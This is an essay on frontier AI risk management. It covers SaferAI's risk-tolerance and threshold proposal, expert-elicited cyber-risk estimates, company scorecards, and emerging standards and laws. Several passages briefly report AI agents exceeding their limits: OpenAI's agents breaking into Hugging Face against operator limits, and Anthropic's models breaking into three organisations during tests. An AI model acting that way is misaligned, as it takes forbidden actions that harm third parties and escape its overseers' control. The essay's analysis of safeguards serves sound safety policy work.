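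NAVER, a South Korean internet company, started closer to the frontier frameworks. NAVER (2024) named two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse, and included biochemical weapons under misuse. For loss of control, it assessed its most capable systems every three months, with an extra evaluation if a system's capabilities rose more than sixfold. For misuse, it used a matrix based on a system's purpose and how much protection it needed.

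NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published in July 2026, is built around a taxonomy of risks and an impact assessment matrix. The Korean news outlet Edaily reports that NAVER replaced a single standard centred on performance with one that also considers context, use and impact, and widened the scope from individual models to services that may combine several. This is an improvement for fairness, which depends on how a system is used.

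NAVER's new matrix is less suited to dangerous capabilities, which a model can have before anyone has built a service around it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, wasn't part of any public service. NAVER would therefore need to keep something like the three-monthly check alongside the matrix.

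## How would a frontier framework work if it were rebuilt as risk management?

NVIDIA, Cohere and NAVER each adapted fairly ordinary corporate methods to frontier AI, whereas the research organisation SaferAI drew on industries that have long managed catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power and aviation. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out which test scores and safeguards would keep risk below that level. Most existing frameworks start instead with an ability that seems dangerous.

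The proposal has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also divides frameworks into four components and notes that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain the same four. Campos and colleagues cite IEC 31010 for their definition of risk identification and say that developers could draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, but they take more of the detail from nuclear engineers, aviation regulators and the boards of listed companies.

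### Finding the risks and setting a limit

A developer would begin with the risks that researchers have already described. It could leave one out only if scientists agreed that the risk was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Some current practice would fail this test. Cohere, for example, leaves out nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because it considers the research on them immature.

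The developer would then use open-ended red teaming to look for risks that nobody has described. Red-teamers probe a model for weaknesses, often within a set category such as cyberattacks, but here they could pursue anything that worried them. Some would come from outside the company, which would promise not to suppress their findings. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. An assessor might have assumed that a model could help with a biological weapon only through what it learned in training. Once users can paste in a stack of research papers, that assumption is wrong, and the developer has to revise any risk estimate that depends on it.

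The developer would also write out, step by step, how each danger could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which start from something like a burst pipe and branch into what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to its possible causes. For an AI model, a scenario might start with a criminal group using the model to find software flaws and end with a hospital losing its records.

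The developer next sets a risk tolerance, which is Campos and colleagues' term for the same kind of limit as Koessler and colleagues' risk threshold. Ideally, it combines probability and severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a bad outcome in words and limit only its probability. One example in the proposal is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

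This is only an illustration, but it would be a very loose limit. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in a decade is about 65%. It is also ambiguous whether the limit applies to all developers together or to each one. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, but if ten developers each adopted 10% as their own limit, the chance of at least one attack could be about 65% every year. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers should set and publish their own only until regulators do.

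The tolerance works like a budget that the company divides among its risks. A company that wants its model to be good at programming might assign most of the budget to cyberattacks and very little to biology. Dividing the budget makes the company notice that its risks add up. But a company that is within its budget has no reason to reduce the risk further, whereas under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") it would have to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so was out of proportion to the benefit.

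### One pair of thresholds, worked through

A developer can't observe a yearly probability of damage while it trains a model, so it needs signals that it can measure. A key risk indicator is a signal of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a signal of how well a safeguard works, such as how often people get past it. Campos and colleagues want developers to set thresholds for these in pairs, so that if the model's score reaches a certain level, the safeguard must reach a certain strength.

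In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must bring its security up to level 3 on a published scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The 60% score is the risk indicator's threshold, level 3 is the control indicator's threshold, and the 1% limit on the yearly chance of that damage is the tolerance. Any two of these determine the third.

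To see how a developer could derive such a pair, suppose gangs break into small firms' computers, lock their files and demand a ransom. The developer asks experts to estimate what would change if the gangs had free use of a model that scores 60% on a hacking test.

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 110 |
| Attacks per gang each year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of breaking in | 40% | 60% |
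| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $100 million | $238 million |

No single figure rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than doubles because the developer multiplies the figures together. The model would add about $138 million a year in expected damage. If the tolerance for this kind of attack is $7 million, the safeguards have to prevent about 95% of the added damage, by the same reasoning as in the biological attack example.

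The developer still has to turn that 95% into something it can test. It might train the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, and find that it refuses 95 out of 100. This isn't nearly enough, because a gang can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a gang that tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance at 5%, the model has to refuse about 99.7% of attempts. So once the model scores 60% on the hacking test, the rule would require it to refuse at least 99.7% of attempts to misuse it for these attacks.

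Suppose red-teamers find that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests. About 18% of persistent gangs would still get through, causing roughly $25 million of added damage a year. The developer has missed its target and must pause development until it has better safeguards. Under ISO 31000, it could record the remaining risk and accept it. The proposal by Campos and colleagues doesn't allow this, so it has the stop rule that the ISO process lacks, although a developer that sets its own risk tolerance could still raise that tolerance.

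Refusals don't stop a gang that has stolen the model's weights, so the developer also needs a control indicator for security against theft. For the most capable models, it also needs evidence that the model itself won't cause harm. Campos and colleagues suggest, as one indicator, the share of the model's internal components that researchers can reliably explain. They acknowledge that by early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that gives strong assurance of this kind. A developer would therefore reach some capability thresholds without an adequate safeguard and would have to stop there.

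### Doing the work before training

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and a team that starts on safeguards just before a release will be under pressure to accept whatever it has. Researchers can also use scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more computing power, to predict roughly which thresholds a model will cross. OpenAI paused many projects in August 2026 while they caught up with a tougher security standard. Earlier planning might have prevented some of that delay.

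Some risk indicators would track the outside world. In the biological example, the number of attempted attacks doubled and the capability test couldn't detect it. A developer that also monitored how often criminals use AI, or which new tools people connect to its models, would have a better chance of noticing such a change. For the same reason, it would keep testing its models after release and check that its safeguards still worked.

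In the governance part, each risk would have an owner, a senior manager responsible for it. A chief risk officer would challenge the owners' decisions but own no risks, because somebody who has promised a release date is badly placed to judge whether the release is safe. Internal auditors would report to a committee of the board, not to the managers they audit, and outside specialists would cover technical subjects the auditors don't understand. Staff could also report problems anonymously. An engineer who discovers that the model refused only 99% of attempts may be several levels below the people who decide on the release, and each manager in between has a reason to make the problem sound less serious.

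### What three other designs add

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework in July 2025 that gives more warning before a halt by sorting models into green, yellow and red zones. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer adds protection and oversight as a model approaches a yellow line, and may have to restrict development or release if it crosses a red one. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework prescribes two published biology benchmarks to test for this. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents it as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's.

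The laboratory soon applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testing models in seven risk areas and placing all of them in the green or yellow zones. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Colours are easy to act on, but two yellow ratings in different areas may not represent the same chance of harm, and nobody can add them up to see how much of a risk budget a model has used.

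The second version of the Shanghai framework has six stages, most of which have the same names as ISO's, such as risk analysis and risk evaluation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion by Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI, refers to IEC 31010 for methods of identifying risks. It also adds four things to consider when setting a threshold: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. The third is the usual capability threshold. The others would help a developer explain why the same capability is more dangerous in one place than in another.

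In the companion, Concordia and Z.AI argue that developers need more cautious capability thresholds for models whose weights anyone can download. SaferAI's pairs show why. Anyone can strip the refusals out of a downloaded model, so in the ransomware case the developer should assume that refusals will prevent almost none of the added damage. To stay within the fixed tolerance of $7 million, the developer must therefore lower the capability threshold to a score at which even unrestricted use of the model would add no more than that much damage.

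The UC Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI is closer to a detailed manual. Campos and colleagues describe its 2023 edition as a profile for NIST's AI risk framework, meaning that it adapts NIST's general advice to one kind of AI. Ziosi and colleagues include a 2025 version among the independent proposals for managing frontier risk. The profile starts from NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), so it would suit a company that already organises its work around them. That company could use NIST's table to find the matching clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

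*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) adds more to the analysis of risk than to the rules about what a company must do next. Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear industry's method of tracing possible accidents and estimating how likely each one is. The paper adapts it in three ways. Assessors search systematically for hazards across aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, so they depend less on a ready-made list of dangers. They trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards. They also record how uncertain they are, and why, in a workbook that guides them through the assessment. Like Campos and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues borrow more from nuclear power and aviation than from ISO's general standards.

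A developer could combine these designs fairly easily, though estimating the risks would be difficult. The developer might use the workbook to estimate a risk, a yellow line as an early warning, and SaferAI's rule to decide when to stop. All of this would fit in an ISO/IEC 42001 management system.

### How experts turn test scores into probabilities

The ransomware table relies on a judgement that a model with a certain score would raise the chance of breaking in from 40% to 60%. No experiment has measured this, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. SaferAI tried this in a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), and later set out the full method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

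The largest application so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic structure as the ransomware table: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage. The baseline figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and most date from before criminals widely used AI.

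Murray and colleagues then invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine experts accepted. They looked at tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and from BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws. For each task, they imagined a model that could complete it and all the easier ones, then estimated what criminals could do with that model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. After discussing their reasons in an online workshop, they made all the estimates again.

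A computer then combined the answers by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplying the values to get a yearly loss. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible losses, which is much more informative than a single figure.

Each expert had to make fifty estimates for this one kind of attack, which is a lot of work. For the other eight kinds, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

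For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The best AI of the time meant Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55% of Cybench, and an OpenAI model that completed 12.5% of BountyBench. (When Campos and colleagues chose 60% on Cybench for their fictional pair in February 2025, leading models scored about 20%.) The estimated damage was higher still with an imagined AI that could complete every task. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the estimates for the imagined AI may now be more relevant.

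For state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the highest possible losses and lowered the average. Part of the fall may therefore come from the method, so I would not read much into it.

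### How wide the uncertainty is

Murray and colleagues had estimates from both human and simulated experts for ransomware attacks on small businesses. The human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, with an average gap of 6%, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference.

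The human experts' results were also very lopsided, with an average above the interquartile range (the middle half of the results). A few very large losses therefore accounted for much of the expected damage, so a developer that planned for a typical result would miss most of the risk.

Experts varied in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), and the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. The simulated experts also made odd mistakes, and sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could do harder tasks.

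Murray and colleagues covered only half of a SaferAI pair, estimating how a higher test score changes the risk but not how a stronger safeguard does, because they assumed that attackers had complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities. They also left out most of what defenders might do in response. They suggest using the figures to compare risks and set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Even the comparisons call for some caution, since eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts.

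Cheaper estimates would still be valuable. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also tests language models as expert panellists, points out that small organisations can't afford human panels and that these panels are too slow for fast-moving fields. Another approach is to revise an old estimate as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using expert opinion alongside historical data, or instead of it when data is scarce, and updating each part of the model as the risks change. If the number of ransomware gangs doubled next year, the developer could change that one figure and check whether its safeguards were still strong enough.

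### How company frameworks score against these ideas

SaferAI based its grades for twelve companies' frameworks on this proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The graders weighted the four parts of risk management equally and marked firm promises higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

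| Part | Best company | Median | Best practice from all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 20% | 75% |

Companies have the most room for quick improvement in governance, where a company could copy much of what it needs from its competitors, and the least in risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the starting point of SaferAI's method, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk models. No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk.

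Three of the graders, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also co-wrote the proposal that supplied the criteria. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company, which came third with 24%. The graders disclose this, and they published a quotation and their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored Cohere fairly or G42 too generously. The scores measure only how much each document contained of what SaferAI wanted to see, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't show how close the company was to being safe.

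Other graders ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI graded only the commitments in the companies' frameworks, and Meta's framework had more explicit threat scenarios. The other assessments also considered work such as safety research.

A company can also score well with a capability threshold that is far too high, because the graders checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They also could not check whether companies kept their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite a commitment to share its evaluation results.

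The documents have changed since they were graded. The graders used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the rewrite that dropped the pause pledge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate sections on identifying systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, which is much closer to the layout SaferAI and ISO recommend.

### Numbers for events that have never happened

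The main objection to this approach is that the numbers look more reliable than they are. "This model adds $138 million of expected damage" sounds like a measurement, but the figure comes from multiplying several guesses. If each of the six factors in the ransomware table were 20% too high, the total would be almost three times the correct figure. A manager who sees only the total may trust it more than the experts who supplied the guesses do.

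The objection is much stronger for biological attacks than for ransomware. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of data on breaches and software flaws, whereas experts on biological risk have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. Next year's ransomware losses will give some indication of whether this year's estimates were reasonable, but an equivalent test of pandemic estimates would involve an actual pandemic. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps the risk below the tolerance.

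They reply that developers who don't state a risk tolerance still have one, but outsiders can't see it. Using words such as "severe" hides the guess without making it more accurate. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who argue about whether a model is "high risk" may never settle it, but if they discover that one expects 110 gangs and the other 1,000, they can look for evidence about the number of gangs.

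The fictional Cybench pair shows how numbers allow useful criticism that a word like "severe" would not. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If a model made a $200 billion problem just 1% worse, it would add $2 billion of damage, four times the $500 million in the example. Either the limit is too strict to be practical or almost any useful hacking ability is unacceptable.

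I think the reply is right that the guesses are unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that every guess should decide a release.

The gap between the human and simulated experts' estimates affects how much damage the safeguards have to prevent. If the human experts put the added damage from ransomware at $138 million, the safeguards have to prevent 95% of it to meet the $7 million limit. If the simulated experts put it at a tenth of that, preventing about half is enough. A company that wants to sell its model would have a reason to prefer the lower estimate, so it should have to choose its method, and say how it will treat the worst plausible results, before it sees either estimate.

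## Who is writing standards for frontier AI risk, and what force would they have?

A developer that chose its method of estimating risk in advance could still change it in the next version of its policy. A standard that many organisations had agreed on would be harder to change, and a law could require the developer to follow it. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose its own method, but in June 2026 an American committee asked for help writing a standard specifically for frontier AI.

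### The American project

The committee belongs to INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which ANSI accredits to develop standards. Its project, INCITS 594202x, is titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the framework will cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and their distinct risks to public safety and security, including cyber and biological threats, throughout the risk-management process. The frontier safety frameworks cover a very similar subject. The announcement doesn't mention fairness or privacy, and it doesn't specify whether the standard will contain capability thresholds or stop rules.

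Anyone from industry, government, universities or civil society can volunteer, but people from companies run the committee. The chair, Rohit Israni, heads CertientAI, and the other officers come from Google, Accenture and Microsoft, according to INCITS's *AI*. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including IBM, Intel, NVIDIA, the tractor maker John Deere and the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports the project. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, was due to chair a discussion of it in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and UC Berkeley.

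The same committee represents the United States in SC 42, the international committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. An American framework could therefore become an American proposal for an ISO standard.

The project probably still had no public draft in December 2026. ANSI was looking for contributors in June, and Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to the end of July, doesn't list a draft. *Standards Action* (2026), ANSI's weekly bulletin, shows the usual next steps. A developer announces a project, and interested parties have 30 days to comment. Later, before approval, the developer opens the draft to comment, for either 30 or 45 days in the bulletin's April issue. The "202x" in the project's number is the bulletin's placeholder for the year of approval.

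### Does a separate project mean that the ISO standards fall short?

INCITS already had a standard on AI risk, because in 2023 it had adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without changes (*Guidance on risk management*, 2023). If its members had thought this was enough for frontier AI, they would have had little reason to start again. The Frontier Model Forum had also argued, in its survey of the frameworks, that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks, partly because developers have to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet.

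SC 42 has identified gaps in its own standards too. In October 2024 it asked its members to vote on a new guidance document, TS 25568. The proposal form, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), says that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not provide controls related to the risks of generative AI systems", and that ISO/IEC 23894 lacks sources of risk specific to generative AI and doesn't give enough detail on what to consider when estimating likelihood.

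This is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the form, ISO may reject a proposal that lacks adequate justification, so anyone who wants a new standard has a reason to find gaps in the old ones. Specialized standards are also common. The existence of ISO 14971, which covers medical devices such as insulin pumps, suggests only that ISO 31000 doesn't contain enough about those devices, not that its process is wrong.

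People at the July meeting seem to have seen frontier AI in much the same way. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) summarises the day under the heading "integrating, not reinventing". It describes risk assessment as an established practice and says much of the remaining work is to fit AI into systems that organisations already run. The speakers also considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for data that nobody has yet. A developer can use a threshold to decide when to act, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

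The separate project is therefore good evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 lack the details that frontier developers need, but it doesn't rule out adding those details to an ISO/IEC 42001 management system.

### What SC 42 and NIST are drafting

TS 25568 would cover very different risks in one document. The proposal first lists the risk that generative AI could help untrained people cause harm, for example with malware or knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. It later lists false answers, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Generative AI also includes systems far from the frontier, such as a small program that draws birthday cards, so the guidance may include little about when to stop training a model.

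It could be more helpful on who is responsible for what. SC 42 points out that it is inefficient to make somebody responsible for a risk at a stage they can't control. For instance, a supermarket that buys access to a chatbot can't filter the developer's training data.

The project leader works for Alibaba, a Chinese developer. Voting closed in January 2025, and the last date in the project plan is January 2027, presumably for publication. A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's draft still lists it at the ballot stage, but the entry may be out of date. The finished document would be guidance, like ISO/IEC 23894.

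Another SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers how to test generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 considered it at a meeting there in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The aim is to make results easier to reproduce and compare. For example, one laboratory might give a model a single attempt at each virology question and report 45%, while another gives it ten attempts and reports 70%. If a developer's threshold is 60%, the model crosses it only under the second method. A testing standard could set the number of attempts, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

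In the United States, NIST is trying to speed up standards-writing by preparing "zero drafts". It collects opinions, writes a fairly complete draft, and passes it to a standards organisation, which may still change it. The first two drafts cover documentation and testing. The documentation draft came out in July 2026 with templates for describing models and datasets, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. The testing draft was still an outline. It would help organisations test against requirements they define themselves, so the company would decide what counts as passing, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

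NIST's separate testing framework, AI 200-2, takes a similar approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everyone. This suits organisations that need different tests, such as a bank and a hospital, but is less suited to two frontier developers whose models could help someone misuse the same pathogen.

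In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published the nearest thing to a stop rule, ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. They cover agents that take significant uninstructed actions and break the limits their operator has set, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied. This creates a fixed point at which work can stop, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prescribe, but leaves the decision to the company's own leadership.

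### How a law can give a voluntary standard force

None of these documents binds anyone by itself. A company has to follow a voluntary standard only if a contract or a law gives it a reason to, and existing laws do this in different ways.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act doesn't name a standard or require developers to adopt one, so a developer could comply with a thin description.

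However, SB 53 also requires developers to comply with the framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Suppose the INCITS standard recommends an outside test for biological risk before every release, and a developer copies this into its framework. The developer would then break the law if it skipped the test. It could remove the promise first, but it would have to publish the new version and justify a material change within 30 days.

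Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, covered AI that plays a large part in important decisions, such as hiring. It gave a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation, if the company was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework about as strict as the Act. The supermarket chain could use this defence if an internal review found that its hiring tool had become unfair and the chain corrected it.

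A credit of this kind can change whenever the law or the document behind it changes. Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 2026, before it had applied to anyone. Because the Act refers to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, a federal revision could also change what qualifies for the credit in Colorado. In February 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing to modify the framework to fit the Trump administration's AI agenda, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026).

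The European Union's AI Act gives standards the most force. Under Article 40, AI systems that conform to a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. The article applies to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and to general-purpose models. A company can meet the requirements another way, but it then has to prove its own compliance, so most will probably prefer the standard.

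A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard, as the Slovenian edition shows, but that alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity. An American framework for frontier AI would be even further from creating one.

### Why Europe wanted its own texts

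The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explained what was wrong with the ISO texts in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido et al., 2024). The AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 start from the organisation and its objectives.

The second objection is that the Act regulates products, not management processes. It requires the supermarket's hiring tool itself to have suitable data, be accurate enough, and let a person oversee it. The Joint Research Centre also wanted requirements clear enough to check, and "consider the guidance in Annex B" is too vague for that.

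The European bodies' joint AI committee therefore started drafting its own standards, including prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. prEN 18286, whose title refers directly to the AI Act, went out for public comment in October 2025. It fills roughly the role that ISO/IEC 42001 might have had.

The Joint Research Centre's objection is stronger evidence against the ISO texts than the American project is, because the Centre compared them with specific legal requirements. But most of those requirements concern systems such as hiring tools and medical software, so a standard could meet the whole objection and still not contain a capability threshold.

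### Audits that will need something to audit against

Illinois will require frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028. An auditor needs criteria, and if no standard exists by then, the obvious criteria are the developer's own promises. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls checking whether a developer kept its promises "compliance assurance", and distinguishes it from "adequacy assurance", which assesses whether the promises are good enough. A developer that promises to test its models for one afternoon, and does so, passes the compliance check and should fail the adequacy check, but only if somebody has set a minimum amount of testing.

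ARI counts three states that have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, and objects that they don't guarantee an adequate one.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 tried to expand the supply of AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 in its original form would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This is a much bigger reward than Colorado's, so it would matter a great deal who wrote the certifier's standards. A body that earns its money from developers and competes for their business has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with the state, avoid conflicts of interest and face public complaints about misconduct.

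The White House chose a voluntary accord instead of a law. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's headline was *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. "Self-police" is a fair description because nobody can enforce the accord in court.

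The accord may still create demand for standards. A company that has agreed to an outside auditor has to tell the auditor what to check, and ISO/IEC 42001 is already in print, with certifiers who know how to use it. It would be a convenient choice, and it would leave the company free to set its own limit on catastrophic risk. (Whether an audit could detect a danger that the company has missed is a separate problem.)

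### Should the industry write its own standard?

The best argument for the industry's role is that developers know the most. ARI, which wants the government to set the standards, agrees that developers have the deepest technical expertise. An official might require a model to refuse 99.9% of dangerous requests without knowing whether anyone can distinguish 99.9% from 99.7%. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum offered to help NIST with such questions, drawing on its member companies' expertise.

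Supporters also want standards written faster. ASTM International (2026), another standards body, warned that AI is advancing faster than the standards it needs. At the July meeting, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Schlenoff noted in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit* that there were still no consensus standards for AI agents.

But it isn't clear that leaving the work to industry is faster. ISO/IEC 42001 took more than four years, even with many companies involved. NIST and its partners published their ten practices in October 2026, five months after a workshop on the subject, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, though a list of practices is easier to write than a standard that has to pass a vote. NIST also drew on its own experience of testing frontier models, which shows that some expertise exists outside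 the companies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, from 2024, had already considered how such government institutes could contribute.

The case against letting companies write the standards is that they will agree on what they already do. Suppose five developers test their models for biological risk for two, three, four, six and eight weeks. If the committee proposes a minimum of two weeks, nobody objects and nothing changes. If it proposes six, three of the five have to delay their releases. That gives all three a reason to argue against it, though each may also sincerely believe that its tests are long enough.

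This is called capture when it happens to regulators, and here a California law could make it worse. If the committee settled on two weeks of testing, the company that tests for eight could cut back to two and still describe itself under that law as following industry-consensus best practice.

The INCITS project is open to anywho wish to join, which reduces this problem somewhat. Its members also include companies such as John Deere, which don't build frontier models and might like stricter rules for those that do. But drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and attending them all is harder for a university lecturer with classes to teach than for someone Google can pay to go.

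ARI proposes instead that developers give advice and the government decides. The regulator would consider what companies have shown to be feasible but wouldn't be limited to that, and safety margins could never fall below those of the previous cycle. In the example, if one company manages eight weeks, the regulator could require eight from all of them. If a company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to halt until they had settled it.

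This is much closer to how aviation works, and it would prevent a developer from loosening its own criterion, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. However, governments also have their own interests. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria", and the changes to NIST's framework were meant to suit a political agenda. ARI tries to limit the government's power by writing the covered risks into the statute and making an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

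Banks and software companies would rather keep standards voluntary. The American Bankers Association and eight other trade groups praised NIST's framework in February 2026 for being flexible and not very prescriptive, ABA Banking Journal reported. Their argument is reasonable for a bank's loan software, because the bank knows its customers and the law already forbids discrimination. It is weak for pathogen risks, because the people at risk aren't the AI developer's customers and can't take their business elsewhere.

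The work of writing standards is probably best divided by subject. Companies should do much of the drafting on how to run a virology test or protect a model's weights, because mistakes there are mostly technical and other experts can catch them. They shouldn't decide how much risk of a pandemic is acceptable, or how good a safeguard must be before a release, because expertise doesn't entitle them to make those choices for everybody else. Legislators can adopt part of a standard, so they could give legal credit for following the INCITS chapters on testing, if those turn out well, and set the thresholds for risk and safeguards themselves.

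## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about a frontier developer?

A developer can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, although no standard for frontier AI is finished. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and IBM has one for its Granite language models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, so a certificate doesn't rule out serious failures. What a certificate shows depends largely on which parts of the company the auditors examined, and outsiders often can't tell which parts those were.

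### How the audit works

The developer first chooses a scope, which lists the AI systems, business units and processes that its management system covers. *From Advisory to Audit* (Sigman and Miller, 2025) recommends that the scope also list what the developer has left out. Sigman works for Schellman, which certified Anthropic and IBM, and Miller works for a consultancy that prepares companies for audits. If a developer includes its chatbot but not its research laboratory, the auditors have no reason to visit the laboratory. The developer must also carry out an internal audit before the certifier arrives.

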